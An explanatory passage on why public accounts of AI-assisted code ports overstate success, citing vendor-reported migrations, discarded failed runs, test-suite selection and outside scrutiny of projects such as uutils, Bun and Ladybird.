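Most accounts of AI ports come from the people who made the ports, some of whom have a commercial interest. Anthropic, which sells the model that did the work, writes that its developers migrated ten code packages in a month. Its article describes two successful migrations but gives no results for the other eight, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Failed ports are also easy to hide. Anthropic's article says that the worst outcome is now to delete the branch and try again. A deleted branch leaves nothing for outsiders to study. Krieger threw away the output of two complete runs before keeping the third, and readers know about the first two only because the third worked.

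People also choose code they can check. Kling began with a part of Ladybird that had tens of thousands of tests. Willison thinks such a test suite, together with a trusted original to compare against, makes this kind of port much safer. A company program with few tests would be a worse candidate, and its owners would be less able to tell whether the port had worked.

Outsiders find different faults from the ones developers announce. The React Compiler's problems became widely known because Oxc's developers needed to use it, and outsiders could examine Bun's errors because its code is public. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Krieger's internal tool this way. Critics can also have a stake. Funk, for example, contributes to the GNU utilities that uutils replaces, and acknowledges that he may overestimate the effect of uutils' bugs.

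Chedeau and mbacarella describe their agents' mistakes in the most detail, and neither was trying to ship a product. But their ports have had little outside use, so almost nobody has had the chance to find the errors they missed. A fairer estimate would require companies to list their ports before they start and publish the same figures for all of them, including the ones they abandon.
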